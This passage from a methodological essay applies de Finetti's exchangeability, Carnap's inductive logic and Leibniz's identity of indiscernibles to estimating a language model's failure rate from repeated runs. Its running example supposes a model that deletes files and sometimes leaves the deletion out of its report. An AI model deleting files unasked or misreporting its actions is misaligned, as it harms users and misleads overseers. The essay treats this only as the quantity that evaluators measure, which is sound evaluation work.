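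Schwarz argues that de Finetti's view has more serious consequences than Diaconis and Skyrms admit. A strict follower of de Finetti has no beliefs about chances and cannot say that radium has a half-life. Two scientists whose beliefs have different symmetries could give very different half-lives after seeing the same data, and no fact would make either of them wrong. Schwarz proposes extending a person's beliefs to pairs of an outcome and a chance hypothesis, using the theorem to supply the probabilities. People can then say that a coin is biased, and can be mistaken about it, without treating the bias as an extra ingredient of the physical world. To deal with the two scientists, Schwarz adds that some priors are objectively better than others, which de Finetti would not have accepted. Schwarz also doubts that an ideally rational person's beliefs would be exchangeable, because some ordered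 patterns seem to call for a different forecast.

Hintikka questions whether de Finetti needed to reject the older language so completely. De Finetti elsewhere explained that, for a subjectivist, "independent" means "devoid of influence on my opinion". Hintikka remarks that this notion seems fairly clear, not nebulous. The difficulty therefore lies mainly with the unknown probability.

De Finetti's own axioms require probabilities to add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events, but not over infinitely many. Cifarelli and Regazzini point out that the integral formula still holds under these axioms, but that the familiar reading of it, in which the runs are i.i.d. given some random quantity θ, may not. That reading depends on the stronger axiom that most mathematicians use, which also covers infinitely many events. De Finetti rejected the stronger axiom partly because nobody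 places infinitely many bets. Gillies thinks this was a mistake, and cites Jon Williamson's argument that a subjectivist can justify the stronger axiom with bets too.

For an evaluator, the dispute affects what the 3% describes. If the latent rate is only a feature of belief, the figure is a forecast, and another laboratory with a different prior may reasonably give a different one. If the rate is a feature of the model, both laboratories are trying to measure the same thing, and if their answers differ, at least one is wrong. On either view, their forecasts can differ widely after five runs but will usually be close after 200.

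### A failure probability defined by the model

Hintikka points to a contrast in de Finetti's work between a biased coin and an urn with an unknown mix of balls. The difference seems to be that the mix in the urn is "an objective fact which can be directly verified" by counting the balls, while nothing inside a coin corresponds to its probability of landing heads. A language model is closer to the urn in this respect.

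With the weights, prompt and sampling settings fixed, the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. If answers have a maximum length and the scoring rule is fixed, the failure probability is

θ = Σ P(answer)

where the sum runs over every answer that counts as a failure.

Suppose every answer has two tokens. The first token begins a delete command with probability 3%, and the second completes it with probability 90%. After any other first token, the second produces a deletion with probability 0.3%. The failure probability is 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.003, or about 3%. This number can be calculated from the model's weights and settings, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the model.

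Nobody can compute this sum for a realistic task, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens give 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers. Evaluators have to estimate θ by sampling runs of the model. The sum also has to include everything else that affects the score. If the model uses a search engine, the search results must be fixed or have known probabilities. If a second language model does the scoring, the sum must include its random choices as well.

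*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* observes that a coin tossed in exactly the same way twice would presumably land the same way both times. Its probability of heads therefore depends on how the tosses vary, which the coin's shape and weight do not determine. A language model's sampling rule, by contrast, specifies how the picks vary.

On deterministic software, θ is in practice very nearly the share of seeds that lead to failure. De Finetti could accept this share as a fact, like the mix of balls in an urn, and still insist that the probability of failure on the next run is a belief. That probability equals the share only for someone who regards every seed as equally likely. Someone who knew the next seed and had already tried it would put the probability at 0 or 1.

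That reply lets evaluators say that a model has a definite failure rate on an item without deciding whether chance is part of the physical world. They need a fully specified computation and a reason to think that the seeds have no connection with the outcome. The puzzle about the dial is also no longer a problem here, because the same calculation that defines θ produces the outcomes.

The argument is weaker when the evaluator does not know the serving set-up, because a model's probability of failing an item depends on that set-up as well as on the weights. Where batching affects the arithmetic, it also depends on the other requests in the batch. The same model can therefore have different failure probabilities on the same item when it is served in different ways.

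If a single set-up handles every run, the runs are i.i.d. given that set-up's failure probability, and the evaluator can estimate this probability without knowing which set-up was used. The prior has to cover uncertainty about the set-up as well as about the model.

Suppose instead that a provider uses two set-ups, one with a failure probability of 1% and the other with 11%, and routes each request at random, with probability 80% to the first and 20% to the second. The runs are still exchangeable, and even i.i.d. given these figures. Their latent rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. Neither set-up has a failure probability of 3%, and the figure depends on the provider's routing as much as on the weights. If the provider later moves all traffic to the second set-up, the rate rises to 11% without any change to the weights, and the evaluator could not have predicted this from the 200 earlier outcomes.

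## Carnap's symmetry postulates

De Finetti's theorem applies to people who already judge a set of runs exchangeable, but it does not justify that judgement. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a justification, arguing that if the evidence does not distinguish one individual from another, it cannot support a prediction about one more strongly than the same prediction about the other.

Carnap worked on inductive logic, a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, from 1942 until his death in 1970. He separated two meanings of probability. Statistical probability is a long-run frequency, which people must discover by observation. Inductive probability, or degree of confirmation, is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) explains it through betting. If a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on some evidence, a person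 with that evidence and no other relevant knowledge would be unreasonable to bet on it at odds higher than 3 to 2. Carnap's symmetry postulate concerns inductive probability.

### Sixteen descriptions of four copies

Suppose a provider hosts four copies of a model, named a1, a2, a3 and a4, and an evaluator runs the same item once on each. A state-description specifies whether each copy passes or fails. One example is "a1 fails, a2 passes, a3 passes, a4 passes", and there are 2⁴ = 16 in all.

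A structure-description specifies only how many copies fail. It groups all the state-descriptions that can be turned into one another by exchanging names. Four copies give five structure-descriptions. Those with no failures and four failures each cover one state-description, those with one failure and three failures each cover four, and the one with two failures covers six.

The probabilities of the 16 state-descriptions determine every other probability. For example, the probability that a1 and a2 both fail is the sum of the probabilities of the four state-descriptions in which they do. Carnap required each state-description to have a positive probability, so that nobody rules out a possibility in advance.

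The symmetry postulate requires any two state-descriptions that differ only by an exchange of individuals to be equally probable. If the individuals are copies of a model, "only a1 fails" must be as probable as "only a3 fails". This is the definition of exchangeability, with the names of copies in place of positions in a record.

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson published the same idea in 1924 as the "permutation postulate", before de Finetti's work on exchangeability appeared. Johnson taught both John Maynard Keynes and Frank Ramsey, but philosophers and statisticians largely overlooked this work until 1965 (Zabell 1984, *Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*). One early reviewer, C. D. Broad, called it very good mathematics and very bad probability. Carnap had read the passage and taken notes on it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he had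 evidently forgotten it by the late 1940s.

### The argument for symmetry

Carnap set out his argument in 1950 with two observed objects and two unobserved ones. Applied to the four copies, it has these steps:

1. The evaluator has seen a1 and a2 fail. This is all the relevant evidence, and it includes nothing about a3 or a4.
2. Exchanging the names a3 and a4 turns "a3 will fail" into "a4 will fail" and leaves the evidence as it was. The evidence therefore stands in the same logical relation to both predictions.
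3. The degree of confirmation depends only on the logical relation between the evidence and the prediction.
4. The evidence therefore confirms both predictions to the same degree.

The conclusion does not fix the degree, which could be 10% or 90% as long as it is the same for a3 and a4. Carnap also allows that the two objects may differ greatly in their empirical properties.

Carnap supports the third step by analogy with deductive logic. "a3 fails" entails "a3 fails or a1 fails", and "a4 fails" entails "a4 fails or a1 fails". Nobody thinks one of these entailments could hold without the other, and Carnap wanted the choice of name to make no difference in inductive logic either. He also notes that writers on probability ask how likely another object is to have a property when s₁ out of s observed objects had it, but never ask which objects those were. An evaluator who reports six failures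 in 200 runs likewise leaves out which runs failed.

The third step is nevertheless the questionable one. Deductive logic treats all names alike, but it doesn't follow that logic alone determines how strongly evidence supports a prediction. People who regard probabilities as personal degrees of belief deny that it does, and don't accept symmetry as compulsory.

The argument resembles the principle of indifference, by which two possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to favour either. Carnap rejected that principle in its general form because it leads to contradictions. Suppose a run can end in completion, refusal or deletion. If we first divide the outcomes into deletion and everything else, the principle gives deletion a probability of 1/2. If we first divide them into refusal and everything else, and then split the remaining half equally between completion and deletion,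 it gives deletion 1/4. Symmetry among individuals avoids this conflict because it does not fix the probability of any outcome.

### When names carry information

Carnap later restricted the postulate to names that have "the same logical nature". It does not cover what he called coordinate languages, in which names, such as times, follow a mathematical structure. If an evaluator labels runs 09:00, 09:01 and 09:02, exchanging two labels can change which runs are neighbours. This matters on the busy service described earlier, where a failure makes another failure more likely on the next run.

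The postulate also doesn't suit objects already known to differ in some distinctive way. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap says that differences between individuals may affect the degree of confirmation only if they are stated in the evidence or the hypothesis. An evaluator could exploit this by leaving an awkward fact out of the evidence, such as the fact that a3 was on an overloaded machine. Carnap's requirement of total evidence rules this out, because a person's actual forecast has to use everything relevant that the person knows.

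Symmetry also depends on the choice of property. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in 1955 with artificial predicates that combine a description with a time. Call a run "reversed" if it takes place before noon and fails, or takes place after noon and passes. Suppose each run has a 3% chance of failing, whatever the time of day, and the runs are exchangeable in whether they fail. The chance that a run is reversed is then 3% in the morning and 97% in the afternoon, so the same runs are not exchangeable in whether they are reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice of property, within Carnap's approach, as a practical question about which language to adopt. Someone has to decide which outcomes to count before making the logical argument.

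### Symmetry without learning

The simplest symmetrical assignment gives each of the 16 state-descriptions a probability of 1/16. If a1 and a2 both fail, four state-descriptions remain possible, and a3 fails in two of them. The chance that a3 fails is therefore 1/2, the same as before the evaluator ran anything.

Under equal weights, more evidence does not change the prediction. Carnap gives a case with 101 individuals, in which the first 100 all have some property. The chance that the last one has it is still 1/2, as it would be if only 50 of the 100 had the property, or none. To adopt this method, he writes, would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". In de Finetti's terms, the mixing distribution puts all its weight on a latent rate of one half. Carnap lists Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Keynes, in one chapter of Keynes's book,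 as supporters of the method.

Carnap's alternative, which he called c*, gives equal probability to the five structure-descriptions and then divides each share equally among the state-descriptions it covers.

| Copies that fail | Number of state-descriptions | Probability of each, equal weights | Probability of each, c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
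| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Suppose again that a1 and a2 fail. The four remaining state-descriptions have c* probabilities of 1/5, 1/20, 1/20 and 1/30, which add up to 1/3. The two in which a3 also fails have probabilities of 1/5 and 1/20, which add up to 1/4. The chance that a3 fails is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/3, which is 3/4.

The forecast rises because c* gives more initial weight to uniform outcomes. "All four fail" is six times as probable as any particular arrangement of two failures and two passes. Philosophers had often tried to justify induction by assuming that nature is uniform, and Carnap replaced that assumption about the world with a rule for assigning initial probabilities.

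Carnap found "good and even compelling reasons" for symmetry but none of that kind for giving structure-descriptions equal weight, because structure-descriptions differ from one another in conspicuous logical ways. He thought that only the consequences of c*, the confirmation function that uses this equal weighting, could justify it.

Symmetry rules out some perverse responses to evidence. In *Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic*, Paris and Vencovská (2018) consider languages with names for infinitely many individuals. In these languages, symmetry guarantees that seeing one individual with a property never makes the next less likely to have it, though it need not make the next more likely to have it. This is the logical counterpart of the rule that the terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence are never negatively correlated.

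Even this guarantee may not hold when the observation is more specific than the prediction. Suppose an evaluator thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the model fails half of its runs but never deletes files. Under the second, it fails a tenth of its runs, and every failure is a deletion. The chance that the next run fails is 30%. If that run ends in a deletion, the second hypothesis must be true, and the chance that the following run fails drops to 10%. Seeing a failure has made the evaluator expect fewer failures, even though the runs are exchangeable.

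### The lambda-continuum

In 1952 Carnap put c* into a larger family of methods, known as the lambda-continuum. Suppose there are k types of outcome, and sᵢ of the s individuals observed so far had outcome i. The chance that the next individual has outcome i is

P(next outcome is i) = (sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ determines how slowly the forecast moves from its starting value of 1/k towards the observed frequency. For pass-or-fail runs, k is 2, and the formula is the Beta rule from the previous section with a and b both equal to λ/2.

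| λ | Chance of failure after 2 failures in 2 runs | Chance of failure after 6 failures in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 2 (c*) | 75% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 58% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Infinite (equal weight on state-descriptions) | 50% | 50% |

At λ = 0 the forecast equals the observed frequency, so after two failures in two trials, a third is certain. Carnap considered certainty on so little evidence hardly acceptable. At the other extreme, no amount of evidence changes the forecast.

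Carnap changed his mind about how to choose λ. In 1952 he compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner replaces when a better one is available. He later preferred to choose on principle rather than by how well a method had performed.

Johnson had followed much the same path. His "combination postulate" of 1924 makes all possible sets of totals equally likely, which leads to c*. Zabell explains in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992) that Johnson replaced it with a less restrictive assumption, now called the sufficientness postulate. It states that the forecast for an outcome depends only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of observations, not on how the other observations divide among the other outcomes. Exchangeability and this postulate together lead to the formula above if there are at least three types of outcome, every record has a positive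 probability, and the observations are not independent.

For pass-or-fail runs, the sufficientness postulate adds nothing, since the number of failures and the total already determine the number of passes. Zabell notes that Carnap needed a further assumption in this case, that the forecast rises linearly with the count. An evaluator can reasonably reject this assumption. Tosses from the earlier bag of 90% and 10% coins are exchangeable, but the forecast for heads never exceeds 90%, however many heads come up in a row. Under the formula, it would approach 100% for any finite λ.

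### Symmetry among copies and symmetry among outcomes

Every method in the lambda-continuum gives a 50% chance that the first pass-or-fail run fails. This comes from a second symmetry, which concerns outcomes instead of individuals. Zabell distinguishes it from exchangeability, which treats the labels on the observations as uninformative. The second symmetry treats the categories the same way, as if they were arbitrary colours.

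Paris and Vencovská give the two symmetries separate names. Constant Exchangeability requires a statement to keep its probability when individuals are swapped. Strong Negation requires the same when a property is replaced by its opposite throughout the statement, so "a1 fails" and "a1 passes" must be equally probable before any runs.

Pooling needs only symmetry among the individuals. Symmetry between failing and passing is a poor assumption when failures are rare. If 200 runs produce no failures and λ = 100, the formula still gives a 50/300, or 16.7%, chance of failure on the next run.

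Carnap's last system, as Huttegger describes it, allows outcomes to start with unequal weights. If outcome i has an initial probability γᵢ, the forecast becomes

P(next outcome is i) = (sᵢ + λγᵢ) / (s + λ)

Setting λ = 100 again and the initial failure probability to 1% gives the previous section's prior for rare failures. After 200 passes, the forecast probability of failure is 1/300, or 0.3%, compared with 16.7% when failure and success start out equally likely. Both priors treat the copies the same way and let the evaluator replace the full record with a count, so an objection to the 50% starting forecast is not by itself an objection to pooling.

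Symmetry among outcomes also depends on how finely someone divides them. Carnap shows this with four objects that may be blue or white. Under c*, the initial probability that all four are white is 1/5, but it falls to 1/15 if dark blue and light blue count as separate colours. Similarly, an evaluator who splits failures into deleted files and overwritten files would lower the initial probability that all four copies pass from 1/5 to 1/15. Carnap's remedy was to use one division for the whole investigation, which removes the contradiction, but the initial probability still depends on the division chosen.

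Carnap himself objected to starting every property at one half, a rule he attributed to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In a language with three basic properties, c* gives an initial probability of 1/8 to having all three and 7/8 to having at least one. If a test counts a failure only when the model writes a delete command, executes it and omits it from its report, the initial probability of failure is 1/8. That may be closer to the truth for a commercial model than one half, but it depends only on the number of conditions in the definition of failure and not on how such models behave.

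### Required symmetry and judged symmetry

Carnap came to distinguish credence, a person's actual degree of belief at a given time, from credibility, the initial probabilities that a rational person would start from and then update on evidence. He required symmetry only of credibility. In a 1971 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that "a nonsymmetric credence function may still be rational", and adds that writers such as de Finetti, who use "probability" for credence, are right to restrict symmetry to special cases.

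For de Finetti, exchangeability was a personal judgement about a particular learning situation. Huttegger stresses that such a judgement presupposes knowledge of the situation. Carnap, in his early work, held that people with no evidence about the order of outcomes ought to assume exchangeability. De Finetti required only that people's forecasts fit their assumptions. On his view, someone who denies that the runs are exchangeable but forecasts with a rule derived from exchangeability is inconsistent.

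Suppose an evaluator who knows only the names of the four copies gives a3 twice the failure probability of the others. Carnap would call those initial probabilities unreasonable, while de Finetti would find them odd but could not call them inconsistent. On Carnap's account, therefore, anyone who departs from symmetry needs a reason, whereas on de Finetti's the person who pools the runs has to defend the judgement behind the pooling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Carnap would have seen this as a real disagreement or a difference of emphasis.

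Johnson was cautious about applying such postulates. Zabell quotes him saying that a logician who formulates one should "indicate very carefully the factual and epistemic conditions" in which it has practical value.

### When one copy is quantised

Carnap describes three observers of the same die. The first knows only that it is a regular cube. The second knows that it is heavily loaded but not which face the load favours. Both should give each face a probability of 1/6 on the next throw. The third knows that the load favours the ace, and should give the ace more than 1/6.

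An evaluator can go through the same three stages. At first the evaluator knows only the copies' names, a1 to a4, so Carnap's argument applies and the evaluator gives all four the same forecast.

Next, the provider reveals that one of the copies is quantised but not which one. Suppose the evaluator expects the quantised copy to fail 20% of its runs and the others 2%. Each copy now has a (20% + 3 × 2%) / 4 = 6.5% chance of failing its first run. The names still carry no information, so the copies remain exchangeable.

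Repeated runs on these copies, however, are not exchangeable. If a1 fails its first run, the chance that it is the quantised copy rises from 25% to 77%. A second run on a1 then has a 15.8% chance of failing, and a first run on a2 has a 3.4% chance. The forecast for a2 falls because only one of the four copies is quantised, and it is now probably a1. An evaluator could still pool one run from each copy, but a log with repeated runs on the same copy would have to record which copy handled each run.

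Finally, the provider reveals that the quantised copy is a3. Exchanging the names a1 and a3 now changes the evidence, so the second step of Carnap's argument no longer holds for that pair, though it still holds among a1, a2 and a4. Carnap's initial probabilities remain symmetrical, because if a1 had been the quantised copy, they would have given it the forecast that a3 now receives. De Finetti would say that the evaluator has adopted a new judgement, partial exchangeability, under which copies are exchangeable only with others of the same type.

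The two approaches can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an evaluator has run an item once on each of 200 copies, none of them quantised, and six failed. The next copy is quantised. When the new individual is already known to have some property, Carnap shows that c* uses only the part of the sample that shares the property. If "fails" and "quantised" are the two basic properties in the language, the chance that the new copy fails is

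(failures among earlier quantised copies + 1) / (earlier quantised copies + 2)

The forecast for the quantised copy is 1/2, because there are no earlier quantised copies. For another unquantised copy, it would be 7/202, or 3.5%. Few evaluators would accept a forecast for the quantised copy that doesn't use the 200 results, because that copy has the same underlying weights at lower precision.

Partial exchangeability avoids this result. It gives the two types of copy separate latent rates, but the evaluator's prior can link them, so that a low failure rate for one type is evidence of a low rate for the other. De Finetti regarded this as a form of reasoning by analogy. Huttegger points out that the influence of one type on the forecast for the other does not last long. Once the evaluator has run the item on enough quantised copies, the results from those copies dominate the forecast for them.

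## The objection that no two instances are identical

Carnap and de Finetti both allow an evaluator to treat different runs alike. A sceptic can object that different runs never are alike, because even two runs on the same machine take place at different times. As an argument, the objection goes:

1. Any two runs or copies differ physically, at least in time and place.
2. Treating runs as exchangeable requires them to be identical in every respect that could matter.
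3. Pooling runs requires treating them as exchangeable.
4. Therefore pooling is never justified.

The argument has a gap because its first premise guarantees only a difference in time and place, which might have no effect on whether a model deletes a file. A copy in Ohio and a copy in Oregon could differ only in location. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought this was impossible, and his reasons give the objection its strongest form.

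### Leaves, drops of water and repeated trials

Leibniz held that no two things are exactly alike, a principle now called the identity of indiscernibles. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, part of a dispute with the English theologian Samuel Clarke, he describes a gentleman who thought he could find two identical leaves in the garden of Herrenhausen. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he searched for a long time without success. Leibniz adds that two drops of water or milk look different under a microscope.

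In his main argument, Leibniz supposes that God has three perfectly similar bodies to arrange. No arrangement would be better than another, so God, who never acts without a reason, could not choose one. Leibniz concludes that no such bodies exist. Under exchangeability, reordering also makes no difference, but this is a symmetry in someone's probabilities, not in the things themselves.

*Leibniz's Letter to Casati (1689)* (2012), a translation of an earlier letter, supplies the missing premise, Leibniz's claim that "there is no purely extrinsic difference". This means that two things never differ only in their relations to other things. If so, the copies in Ohio and Oregon must also differ internally, and an internal difference might affect a run. The philosopher Rodriguez-Pereyra reads Leibniz as holding a very strong version of the principle, on which not even two possible things could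 be perfectly similar internally.

Other versions are weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* notes that any two things, A and B, trivially differ because only A has the property of being A. Versions worth debating exclude such properties, and the strongest also excludes relations to other things. Two newly made Pepsi cans might be a counterexample to the strongest version, but one of them could have an unnoticed extra atom. The philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres with the same size, colour and temperature. If such a universe is possible, even some of the weaker versions are false.

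An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute. In *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, Clarke rejects Leibniz's principle but agrees that no two leaves are exactly alike, because they are "very much compounded". The same is surely true of two servers, so the first premise holds for real machines.

De Finetti also seems to support the objection. In *Bayesianism* (1974), he complains about the habit of using "event" for a whole class, such as a coin landing heads, and calling the individual tosses "trials" of it. Once the class has a name, people feel entitled to assume that its members are equally probable and even independent. He holds that a probability always concerns one well-specified event, such as the wreck of a particular ship on its next voyage, and that "every relevant circumstance must be realistically pondered case by case."

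On this view, run 57 of the file-deletion scenario is a separate event, with its own time, machine and queue of competing requests. Describing runs 57 and 58 as runs of the same item does not alone justify giving them the same failure probability. But de Finetti also thought it useful to compare similar events. He asked people to make the judgement of similarity openly, and he used exchangeability to express it.

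### Equal probabilities for unlike runs

The phrase "could matter" in the second premise has two possible meanings. If it covers any difference that could conceivably affect the outcome, no two runs would be exchangeable. But the definition of exchangeability constrains only the evaluator's probabilities, and Carnap's argument for symmetry also allowed the individuals to differ greatly. De Finetti, in the preface reproduced in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, writes that a symmetry has probabilistic significance for people if it leads them to assign equal probabilities.

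Alternatively, "could matter" might cover only differences that would change the evaluator's probabilities. The second premise is then true, but the first no longer shows that any two runs differ in a way that matters. For example, runs 57 and 58 have different identification numbers, but hardly anyone would change a forecast because of that.

Runs don't have to be identical to be exchangeable, as seeds show. On deterministic software, two runs with different seeds differ in the respect that matters most, yet an evaluator who picks the seeds at random can treat the runs as exchangeable. The evaluator needs the runs to differ, because runs that were identical in every relevant respect would share a seed and count as a single result.

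Clarke made a related point against Leibniz: "Two things, by being exactly alike, do not cease to be Two." Philosophers distinguish numerical difference (being two things rather than one) from qualitative difference (being unlike). An evaluator who counts failures needs numerically different runs. If pooling required runs to match even in time and place, there could be only one run and nothing to pool it with.

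### When the difference is unknown

The sceptic can reply that a relevant difference between runs still exists even if the evaluator doesn't know about it. Clarke's letter gives an example that fits this reply, although he used it to argue about motion. A man shut in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is at rest or sailing smoothly, but the motion is real, and he would feel its effects if the ship suddenly stopped. Similarly, an evaluator might pool 200 runs without knowing that a few went to a faulty machine, and discover the problem only when the provider sends that machine more traffic.

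In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), de Finetti also warned against treating ignorance as an opinion. He pointed out that not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees. Zero also means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit. He was criticising people who claim to have no opinion but use uniform priors, and the argument also applies to machines, because having no view on whether the choice of machine matters is different from believing that it doesn't. In the 1974 preface, he criticised the logical view of probability, Carnap's tradition, for finding symmetries in sentences about the facts instead of in the facts themselves.

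The sceptic's reply is correct about the facts, but a forecaster can use only the available evidence. If the provider assigns the 201st run to a machine in the same haphazard way as the first 200, the pooled rate is a reasonable forecast for that run, even if the machines differ. The forecast applies to a run whose machine is unknown. It could be badly wrong for a run on a particular machine, so the evaluator should not present it as a statement about every machine.

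Ignorance justifies exchangeability only if it extends to how the runs are grouped. Suppose a service has two machines, one of which fails 1% of its runs while the other fails 11%. The evaluator knows that one machine handled the first 100 runs and the other handled the last 100, but not which machine came first. Every run then has a 6% chance of failing. Runs 1 and 2 used the same machine, so the probability that both fail is

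½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.11² = 0.0061

Runs 1 and 101 used different machines, so the probability that both fail is

0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011

Exchangeability requires these two numbers to be equal, so the runs are not exchangeable, even though the evaluator has no reason to expect a failure on one run more than on another. As de Finetti describes in his 1974 paper, people often mistakenly assume that events are independent because none directly influences another, and overlook a cause that affects many of them. In this example, the common cause is the machine.

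### What digital copying adds

Two copies of a model's weights are identical if they contain the same bits in the same order, and a program can check every bit. No comparable test exists for two coins or two patients, and fine enough measurement usually shows that they differ.

Philosophers call a shared pattern a type and each physical example of it a token. The word "leaf" printed twice gives two tokens of one type. Two copies of a model on different chips are different tokens, but their weights can be of exactly the same type.

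Digital hardware also prevents most physical differences from affecting the result. A chip treats one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0, so small variations in voltage normally leave the bits unchanged. If two working chips carry out the same operations in the same order, they should get the same answer even if one has a few more atoms. In a coin toss, by contrast, a slightly harder flick can turn heads into tails. An evaluator therefore has a physical reason to disregard most differences between copies, which is better than just lacking evidence that they matter.

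But the protection covers only what the copies share. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that a developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the agent's entire conversation so far. Runs of one item are comparable only if they share the system prompt and the earlier conversation as well as the weights.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe David Chalmers's distinction between a model, which is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define, and the instances that carry it out. Chalmers declines to treat the model as the individual behind a conversation, partly because the same model behaves very differently in different contexts. A single conversation can also involve two models if a service switches between a standard model and a reasoning model, so one run may use more than one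 set of weights.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses the view that AI systems are the same if they are equally trustworthy across contexts, whatever their physical make-up. This could be a sensible way to classify products, but it cannot justify pooling, because the evaluator is testing the copies to find out how trustworthy they are.

Even when the weights match, the serving set-up can change the results. *Aynaz* (2026) describes a program that uses small language models to explain words and figures in documents. Its developers tested it on the same 131 cases twice in one day, and moved the models from two graphics processors to one between the tests. The seed and the software build stayed the same, and the program's 131 answers were identical to the last byte. A second model judged these answers, and the move also changed the configuration of its server. It changed 24 of its 131 verdicts,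 although its prompt and the answers had not changed. In three earlier tests under one fixed configuration, its verdicts were identical on all 120 cases the tests shared.

The same move had no effect on one model's output but visibly changed the other's. The effect on the overall score was small. The program's measured accuracy at identifying the right sense of a word was 98.9% with one judge configuration and 97.8% with the other. A difference between set-ups can change many individual results without changing the pooled rate much, so an evaluator has to measure both.

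An evaluator using a commercial service may not know whether the set-up has changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models on shared services gave stable judgements. When identical requests were repeated the next day, agreement was 0.78, well below the 0.99 required in advance. Rankings repeated within the same period had a correlation of only 0.400, against a required 0.90, so the one-day gap cannot explain all the instability. Disagreement between runs does not by itself refute exchangeability, because i.i.d. runs also disagree. But the results support Zhu and Zhang's conclusion that a model name on a shared service does not identify a fixed measuring instrument.

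### Randomising over machines and times

Randomisation makes results exchangeable even if the machines differ and the evaluator knows how they differ. Suppose an evaluator can use any of a provider's 50 machines during one day. If a slot is one machine for one hour, there are 1,200 slots. Assume that a run in any given slot would have a definite result, which does not depend on what the evaluator does in the other slots. The machines can differ in any way and can get better or worse during the day.

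The evaluator numbers the slots, shuffles the numbers and uses the first 200 slots on the shuffled list. The results, recorded in that order, are exchangeable because the shuffle makes every order of the slots equally likely. The ten transcripts read in random order are exchangeable for the same reason.

The shuffle also justifies a standard error. Drawing n slots without replacement from N multiplies the binomial variance by (N − n)/(N − 1). With 200 slots out of 1,200 and a true rate of 3%, the standard error falls from 1.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The calculation does not require any two machines to have the same failure probability.

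The conclusion applies only to the slots that could have been on the list, which were on those 50 machines on that day. The shuffle gives no reason to expect the same rate next month or in a data centre outside the test. Shuffling the log after the test would not help, because that adds no evidence about machines or times that the runs missed.

Randomisation also helps when there are several items. If an evaluator runs the 40 scenarios of design B in a fixed order, a change in the service at noon affects only the later scenarios, and they will look harder or easier than they are. If the evaluator shuffles the 200 runs, the change will probably affect some runs of most scenarios. The model will still fail harder scenarios more often, so shuffling does not make different scenarios equivalent.

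Customers of a commercial service can usually carry out only part of this plan. They can choose when to send a request and sometimes which region receives it, but the provider chooses the machine. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on programming problems, the researchers sent requests in batches and did not know the order in which the provider processed them, so their checks could detect effects connected with a run's label but not drift over time. They also note that caching, in which a provider reuses earlier work, would violate their assumption that runs of a problem are conditionally independent. Caching could violate the slot assumption above for the same reason.

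An evaluator who assigns runs to slots at random can still use the record of where each run went. Suppose 30 of the 200 runs went to slots on newly installed machines, and all six failures were among those 30. If the machines made no difference, this would happen about once in 139,000 shuffles. The results were exchangeable before the evaluator looked at the slots, and the average over the 1,200 slots is still a valid target. But after seeing this pattern, the evaluator would no longer make the same forecast for old and new machines.

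### Combining runs that are not exchangeable

The third premise is false as it stands, because an average can be informative even when the runs behind it have different failure probabilities. Suppose n runs are independent and have failure probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, with mean p̄. The expected failure rate is p̄. Its variance is

( 1/n² ) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = ( p̄(1 − p̄) − V ) / n

where V is the variance of the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Since V cannot be negative, the ordinary binomial formula gives a standard error that is either right or slightly too large.

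For example, suppose the earlier provider, whose two set-ups fail 1% and 11% of the time, sends exactly 160 runs to the first and 40 to the second. The true standard error of the 3% average is 1.17 percentage points, and the binomial formula gives 1.21. The formula requires the runs to be independent, so it does not cover the earlier case in which an unknown machine handles a whole block of runs.

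The evaluator can also correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting. Suppose the evaluator runs the item 100 times on each set-up and sees one failure on the first and 11 on the second. The pooled rate is 6%. If the first set-up handles 80% of customers' requests, weighting the two observed rates by 80% and 20% gives a better estimate of the failure rate customers face. That estimate is 3%, with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. It uses all 200 runs, but the evaluator must know which set-up handled each run and how the provider divides its traffic.

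An evaluator who does not want a single average can use partial exchangeability. Huttegger explains that, under a version of de Finetti's theorem for this case, the runs are a mixture of independent trials that are identically distributed within each type but not necessarily across types. Grouped estimates based on this idea also help when failure rates differ between items.

Small differences between copies lead to small errors. If every copy's failure probability lies between 2.8% and 3.2%, a forecast of 3% is wrong by at most 0.2 percentage points for any of them. With 200 runs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, six times as large, so treating the copies as identical adds little to the uncertainty. With about 7,300 runs, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, and ignoring the differences is harder to defend. The objection therefore becomes stronger as evaluators collect more runs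 and report narrower intervals.

### The differences worth naming

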